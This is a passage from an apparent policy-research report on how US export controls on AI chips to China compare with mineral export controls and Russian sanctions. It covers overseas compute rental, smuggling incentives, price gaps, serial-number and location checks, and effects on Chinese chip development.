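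A smaller build-up of stocks could still be missing from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia classifies sales by the headquarters of its direct customer, so a Taiwanese server maker's purchase counts as Taiwanese even if the servers go to India or Malaysia. The deadline was cancelled two days before it was due, so some buyers may have kept to their original plans.

### Renting computing power abroad

Chinese companies could use restricted chips without importing them by renting computing power in other countries. BIS had earlier advised that export controls did not cover this service because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres by November 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in 황's *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체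 우회 사용 차단 추진* (2026).

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that capacity rented overseas by Chinese companies would provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The 2027 forecast predates the new rule on remote access.

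Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that South-East Asian data centres have rented more capacity to Chinese customers since the first chip controls in October 2022. The controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to rent, but do not explain all of the growth. Malaysia has relatively cheap electricity and good undersea cable connections, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance also serve customers in the region. American cloud companies have expanded there too, although they can buy the same chips at home.

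To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need records of which chips Chinese companies rented and how much similar companies from unrestricted countries rented in the same places. Without those records, they cannot tell how much of the rented computing Chinese companies would have done at home without the controls.

### What Chinese companies would have bought

China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews. A fifth of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would have been about $21.5 billion, nine times its licensed Hopper sales to China. However, the $21.5 billion figure is a poor estimate of what Chinese companies would have bought without controls.

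Nvidia might not have been able to make the extra chips. Kress told investors that demand far exceeded supply, so more sales to China might have meant fewer sales elsewhere, with little change in total revenue. Without US export restrictions, Beijing might still have limited purchases to support Chinese chipmakers, or it might have had less reason to worry about depending on American suppliers.

Orders for permitted chips suggest that demand remained high. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US rules, for over $35 billion at list prices. That is about twice the value of all H20 imports before April 2025, at a similar price per chip. But the companies might have ordered fewer of these cards if they could have imported stronger chips, and they may have ordered more than they needed because they feared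 another cut-off.

Nvidia's revenue in China was $7.88 billion in the quarter to July 2026, nearly twice that of a year earlier. H200s contributed less than $890 million, and Lianhe Zaobao attributes the rest to products such as gaming hardware. Some customers may have used these products for AI, as Chinese start-ups do with workstation chips, so the split between AI and other sales is uncertain.

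### First reactions to the November 2026 rule

Anticipating that Washington would restrict remote access, several Chinese companies had contacted overseas data centres about reserving Nvidia capacity by 12 November 2026, four days before BIS released the rule. A major cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. Traders in China had also begun stockpiling restricted chips because they expected tighter enforcement against smuggling.

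Reserving rented chips gives a Chinese company less security than stockpiling them. The new rule also covers chips already delivered, so a company with a signed rental contract could still lose access if the data centre it rents from does not get a licence.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10–14% of its annual revenue at the October quarter's rate. Nvidia expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its chips. If it can supply those customers instead, affected data centres could lose tens of billions of dollars' worth of purchases without reducing Nvidia's sales.

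China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*), and the Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. A property consultant in Malaysia told The Straits Times that investors had stayed but become more selective (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

Analysts at two Malaysian investment banks expected little immediate harm to data centre builders, whose customers are mainly American technology companies. Those at one bank expected chip orders for data centres already under construction to remain largely intact for six to 12 months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Those at the other, Kenanga, planned to watch whether non-US operators slowed their expansion.

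## How far the mineral findings carry over to chips

The same licensing rule can affect a metal and a chip differently because buyers can store, disguise or replace one more easily than the other. A Chinese company can also rent a chip in Malaysia and use it remotely, whereas a factory has to take delivery of gallium to use it.

### Eight properties compared

| Property | Controlled minerals | Leading AI chips |
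|---|---|---|
| Loss of value in storage | Small | Large, as faster generations arrive |
| Ease of substitution | Very low in the short run for many uses | Low for training the largest models, higher for other work |
| Value per kilogram | From about $36 (antimony) to $10,500 (terbium oxide) outside China | About $2,900 for a B300 server at its American price, assuming it weighs 140 kg |
| Telling units apart | Hard once someone melts or mixes the metal | Easy, because each chip has its own serial number |
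| Need for maker support | None | Useful for repairs, but smuggled servers sell without it |
| Number of sellers | Several Chinese producers under one licensing ministry | One dominant designer, one main manufacturer and many resellers |
| How prices are set | Private deals, which price agencies survey | Nvidia negotiates with large customers, and traders quote resale prices |
| Remote use | Impossible | Possible over the internet |

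How well a good keeps its value in storage matters most for stockpiling. Germanium bought in 2023 was just as useful in 2025. A two-year-old chip also works as well as it did when new, but its owner's competitors may have bought faster ones. Age matters less to a weapons maker that has designed a missile around a particular chip and needs that exact chip, so it can stockpile ordinary electronics much as it stockpiles metal.

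AI servers are far easier to smuggle than antimony because they are worth much more per kilogram, but they have no such advantage over the most expensive rare earths. At the prices quoted in earlier sections, a smuggler would have to move about 77 tonnes of antimony, half a tonne of gallium, 105 kg of terbium oxide or two B300 servers to make $1 million from the price gap, before costs.

The number of sellers affects how easily a government can track goods. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes using this concentration to build a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity.

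The concentration ends once the chips are resold. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a few large distributors that supply a worldwide network of small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what resellers do unless they know of a planned diversion, and American rules do not let them claim ignorance if they ignored warning signs.

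### What the semiconductor elasticity measures

Aguilar and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.10 for rare earths and 0.75 for semiconductors. If these elasticities stayed constant, the price of semiconductors would have to rise about 2.5-fold to halve their use relative to other inputs, compared with about 1,000-fold for rare earths. Using the higher elasticity and accounting for China's dependence on imported semiconductors, they estimate that tighter American controls would reduce output by less than 0.1%.

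The 0.75 figure covers semiconductors in general and may be too high for leading AI chips. A company that trains large models can replace some computing power with better data or more engineers, but probably not most of it.

The figure also leaves out the substitution that Chinese companies have relied on most, which is between sources of computing power. They have bought weaker chips that American rules permit and rented restricted ones in other countries. Both options still use semiconductors, so a particular Nvidia chip can be fairly easy to replace even if computing power is hard to replace with other inputs.

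The output estimate is weak evidence of whether the controls achieve their purpose. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI development cares about which models the rival can train and run. A 0.1% fall in the rival's national output could come with a large effect on those models or almost none.

### Price gaps

Chip prices support the finding that licensing creates price gaps. In mid-2026 a B300 server cost about 2.75 times as much in China as in the United States, a much wider gap than graphite's but narrower than those for gallium, terbium and yttrium.

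Remote use may explain why chip prices have not diverged as far as mineral prices. If a Chinese company could rent a server's computing power abroad for $900,000 over the server's useful life, it would have little reason to pay much more for a smuggled one, unless it needed to keep its data in China. Ageing also limits what a buyer will pay, because the buyer has only a few years to earn back the price. Nothing comparable limits what a factory will pay for the gallium it needs to keep its production line running.

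Researchers could use the November 2026 rule on remote access to test this explanation. If the rule blocks much of the rental trade, resale prices in China should rise relative to American prices. Stricter enforcement against smuggling would have the same effect, so researchers would also need data on rental prices.

Chips also resemble gallium in that buyers with official permission can pay far less than the resale price. Approved Chinese companies seem to have paid less than a third of traders' asking price for H200s, and a factory with an old gallium contract had a similar price advantage.

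### Buying before a deadline

Chinese graphite exports rose in the last month before licensing began, but the evidence of early buying is much weaker for chips. Nvidia's accounts show no clear surge before the AI Diffusion deadline in May 2025. The alleged burst of Supermicro shipments that spring and Chinese companies' attempts to reserve rented capacity in November 2026 are consistent with early buying, but one smuggling network and a few negotiations are not enough to establish a general pattern.

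Because chips age, buying them long before they are needed is expensive. Early buying might also not show up in Nvidia's revenue because the company's output is limited. When customers already want more chips than Nvidia can supply, a rush of orders lengthens the queue without increasing sales. Order books would therefore show early buying better than revenue does, but Nvidia does not publish orders by country.

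### Western electronics in Russia

Russia's imports of Western electronics are a test case that falls between metals and AI chips. They are branded manufactured goods like AI chips, and many are semiconductors, but as with metals, most are sold in bulk and researchers can track them through customs records.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and their partners restricted these exports after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The restrictions were closer to a ban than to case-by-case licensing, so the results show how buyers behave when they are refused. Financial sanctions accompanied the restrictions and may explain some of the effects.

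Russia seems to have stocked up before the invasion. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study for the KSE Institute in Kyiv, covers the 50 types of goods that matter most to Russian weapons production. Russia's imports of integrated circuits, the most sensitive group, from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. Nobody had announced new controls, but the Russian government could anticipate them because it knew its invasion plans.

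Korhonen and Simola (2024) found similar evidence in a Bank of Finland study, *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*. They estimate that exports of battlefield goods to Russia grew 24% to 32% more than exports of unsanctioned technology in the year before the invasion, but caution that the recovery from the pandemic may have contributed.

#### How much trade found another route

Korhonen and Simola's difference-in-differences study compared exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned technology to Russia, separately for 26 countries that imposed sanctions and 14 that did not. The sanctioning countries' exports of sanctioned goods fell from $2.4 billion a month in 2021 to $0.3 billion in 2023, while the other countries' rose from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion. The increase therefore offset about 38% of the fall in value.

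The result for battlefield goods depends on the statistical method. In the main estimate, the non-sanctioning countries' exports of these goods rose about 110% more than their exports of unsanctioned goods. A second method, which gives large trade flows more weight, shows no extra increase. Both results could be right if many small flows grew quickly while the largest ones did not.

Country totals cannot show whether a Chinese export to Russia is a Chinese product or a Western one that a Chinese trader resold. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) and several universities, solves this problem by using records of individual Russian imports from 2016 to 2023, which include trademarks. With these records, the economists could identify, for example, an American-brand phone made in China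 and sold by a trader in the United Arab Emirates.

Direct exports of Western brands to Russia fell by about 70%. Resale through neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the lost trade in industrial and dual-use goods. Russian buyers also switched to neutral brands, which replaced another 39% of the lost trade in industrial goods and 23% in dual-use goods. More than half of the lost dual-use trade therefore had no replacement in these records.

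Traders in neutral countries began gaining market share in the second month after the sanctions, and their share levelled off only in mid-2023. Nearly a quarter of Western-brand imports involved a combination of product, brand and exporting country that was new to the data. An enforcement agency that watched only established routes would have missed these imports.

Imports fell most for brands whose owners had announced a full withdrawal from Russia, but neutral traders' share of those imports rose by 44 percentage points, compared with 21 points for brands whose owners had only paused new investment. Nvidia's refusal to repair smuggled servers may similarly make diversion more expensive while leaving the business to intermediaries.

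European exporters declared some goods for Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan and sent them through Russia, where they disappeared. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, detected this with mirror statistics. The destination countries had no import record for about half of the abnormal exports that the EU and the United Kingdom recorded.

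The increase in exports of sanctioned goods to these three countries equalled only about 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia. The 10% and one-fifth figures cannot simply be added, because the two studies measure the lost trade differently. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, the missing trade in those goods declined relative to other goods.

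#### What Russia paid

Estimates of the mark-up vary widely. The trademark study found that Western-brand goods became almost 20% more expensive relative to neutral brands of the same products, and the premium reached about 25% by mid-2023. In *Working Around Sanctions*, a study for the French research institute CEPII, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that Russian import prices rose by 13% on average but by 122% for strategic goods.

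The two studies cover different goods and make different comparisons. If Chinese companies raised the prices of their own brands in Russia, the premium in the first study would shrink. Emlinger and Lefebvre's estimate would include the increase, because they compared the prices that exporters in the same country charged Russia and other buyers for the same type of product. Both studies use unit values, which also rise if buyers choose more expensive models within a product category.

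Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the general price increase to exporters' higher profit margins and a smaller part to transport and insurance costs, which rose much more for strategic goods. Switching to more expensive suppliers did not cause the increase. Before the invasion, goods from the sanctioning countries cost 78% more on average than the same types of goods from elsewhere, which suggests that Russia often had to accept lower quality.

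A 122% price increase corresponds to a break-even loss rate of 55%, not far below the 64% for a B300 server in mid-2026. A 25% premium would correspond to a break-even loss rate of only 20%.

#### How much reached Russia

Researchers disagree about how much the controls reduced Russia's supply. Risinger and colleagues find that imports of the 50 priority goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period. But Bruegel's *Use the financial system to enforce export controls on Russia* reports that imports of goods important to the war effort had essentially returned to their pre-invasion level in 2023, at $12.5 billion. Emlinger and Lefebvre find that other suppliers fully replaced 73% of strategic products, though their summary puts the share at two-thirds.

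The trade records may differ as well as the lists of goods. Russia no longer publishes its customs data, so Risinger and colleagues rely on what other countries report exporting. The United Arab Emirates reports nothing at this level of detail, and Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that they undercount the trade, so the true fall was probably smaller than their estimate. Higher prices, by contrast, would make the estimate understate the fall in quantity. If all prices had risen by 122%, imports that had fully recovered in value would still have been 55% lower in quantity.

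### Rerouting and lasting shortages

The mineral finding on rerouting carries over most directly to chips. Antimony reached the United States through Thailand and Mexico, Western electronics reached Russia through Turkey and Hong Kong, and Nvidia servers allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Singapore. Serial numbers did not prevent the servers' rerouting because nobody regularly checked where they were after delivery.

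The amount of rerouting is much less certain for chips. The Russian studies could compare the records of many countries and, until 2023, examine individual Russian imports, but no comparable Chinese record exists for smuggled servers. Risinger and colleagues write that China buys so many electronics from the sanctioning countries that the export totals would not show what it resold to Russia. Malaysia's purchases of AI servers for its own data centres could hide diverted ones in the same way.

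Routes can also change within weeks. India's monthly exports of one group of priority goods to Russia were $1 million to $10 million in 2023, rose to $137 million in August 2024, and fell to $7 million in September. In July, an American official had reportedly warned Indian banks about handling such trade. The timing suggests that threatening banks can close a route quickly, although some of the trade may have moved to countries that publish no data.

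Russia's experience also matches the finding that shortages last for some goods and not for others. Its recorded imports of integrated circuits remained well below their earlier level, and Hong Kong replaced only part of the Dutch supply. KSE's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) reports that Russia had found no substitutes for many Western products, particularly advanced electronics. Imports of bearings, optical parts and similar components probably fell little, because Russia found new suppliers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. The difference seems to depend on how many manufacturers can make each product.

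AI chips partly fit this pattern. Chinese companies could order millions of permitted graphics cards, while the most powerful servers sold for far more than their American price. But the American performance limit determines which chips are scarce in China, whereas Chinese officials chose to allow magnets to be exported more freely than oxides.

A shortage of chips is harder to interpret than a shortage of metal because chips can be used remotely. A jet-engine maker needs yttrium on hand to coat its parts, but a company in Shanghai without advanced chips may still have plenty of computing power in Malaysia. The number of chips inside China therefore understates the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

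### Serial numbers and location checks

Chips should be easier to police than metals because each chip has a serial number that inspectors can check. Suppose a Malaysian data centre is supposed to hold 1,000 chips but has secretly sold 200. An inspector who picks 20 of the 1,000 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Gallium has no such identifier, so a warehouse that had sold some of its stock could borrow another company's metal for the day, and the inspector would probably not notice.

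This calculation assumes the inspector has an accurate list and sees real chips. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped over time, not what each site holds now. BIS requires inventory logs only from data centres with validated end-user status.

The Supermicro case shows how a seller can deceive inspectors who do visit. Prosecutors allege that the defendants displayed non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. To detect such replicas, inspectors would have to test the machines as well as read the labels.

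Location checks could reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs digitally to prove its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because network congestion also causes delays.

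Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly effective and think it could be in use within about a year. Its main weakness is that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, where much of the diversion could take place. They argue that even an imperfect check can help if it makes diversion more expensive.

However, detecting a diverted chip does not recover it. If authorities discover the diversion only after the buyer has paid, they must punish the seller in 81% of cases to make smuggling unprofitable, under the same assumptions that gave a break-even seizure rate of 34% for B300 servers in mid-2026.

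A chip that stopped working outside its permitted country would be a stronger deterrent, because few buyers would pay full price for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposals for hardware controls and ranks this kind of control among the least mature. On-chip metering, which would count a chip's calculations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to be widely adopted, according to an estimate Ansari cites. Most chips already in use would still lack it.

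Location checks also miss remote use. A chip can stay in Malaysia and pass every location check while a company in Shanghai rents it. To catch this, auditors would have to examine who a data centre's customers are and how much computing power each receives. Avellar and Grunewald also propose such audits but expect them to be less effective than location checks.

Chips are in principle easier to trace than metals, but high resale prices still make diversion attractive. Better tracing will deter it only if investigators act before the chips reach China or can punish the sellers afterwards.

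### Whether scarcity speeds up Chinese chip development

After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, foreign manufacturers patented more methods for reducing their use of these metals. Alfaro and colleagues link this response to three conditions: rare earths were hard to replace, their supply was slow to expand, and one country controlled most of it. Leading AI chips broadly meet the same three conditions.

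As with rare earths, the more companies spend on chips, the more they gain from finding ways to use fewer of them. At the semiconductor elasticity of 0.75, tripling the price of chips would raise spending on them by about 32% relative to other inputs. At an elasticity of 0.3, which may be more accurate for leading AI chips, relative spending would more than double.

Using fewer or weaker chips is the closest parallel to the designs that save rare earths. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a large model on H800s, partly by reorganising how the chips exchanged data to cope with their slower links. This shows that developers can adapt to a restriction, but not that controls increased innovation overall, since AI companies everywhere had reasons to reduce their computing costs.

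Making rival chips is more like opening a new mine than redesigning a product, and after 2010 opening mines took longer than redesigning products. Restrictions by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands on sales of chipmaking equipment also hinder Chinese chipmakers. Aguilar and colleagues expect tighter American controls to accelerate Chinese investment in domestic technology, but think the controls could also delay production and raise its cost.

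Some argue that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by creating demand for their chips. A company that cannot count on getting Nvidia chips has reason to buy weaker Chinese ones, and its orders help pay for the next design. Beijing strengthened this effect by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 and limiting imports of its H200.

Sceptics can reply that China had supported its chipmakers through a national investment fund since 2014, long before the first American AI chip controls. The comparison with 2010 may also be too favourable to China, because Chinese chipmakers started well behind the leaders, while the Japanese and European manufacturers that lost rare earth supplies were already among the world's best at making motors and magnets.

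Forecasts of China's chipmaking capacity are inconclusive. Aguilar and colleagues cite an industry projection that China would have only 2% of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips (below 10 nanometres) by 2032, up from none in 2022. But Huawei was already selling a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor in 2023, so the projection's starting point was soon out of date. Making AI chips in the quantities that Nvidia sells is still much harder than making a phone processor.

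Aguilar and colleagues argue that partial and temporary restrictions on rare earths weaken the incentive to develop alternatives. Licensing some chip sales could have the same effect, which is an argument for selling China chips somewhat below the best. This works only if Beijing allows the purchases, and it has often refused.

There isn't enough evidence to say whether the mineral findings carry over to chips. Researchers could adapt Alfaro and colleagues' method by comparing patents in Chinese industries that need restricted chips with those in industries that use ordinary ones, before and after October 2022. They could then make the same comparison in countries with unrestricted access to the chips. Rising sales of Chinese AI chips would be weaker evidence, because Beijing's import limits would increase those sales even if the United States lifted its controls.
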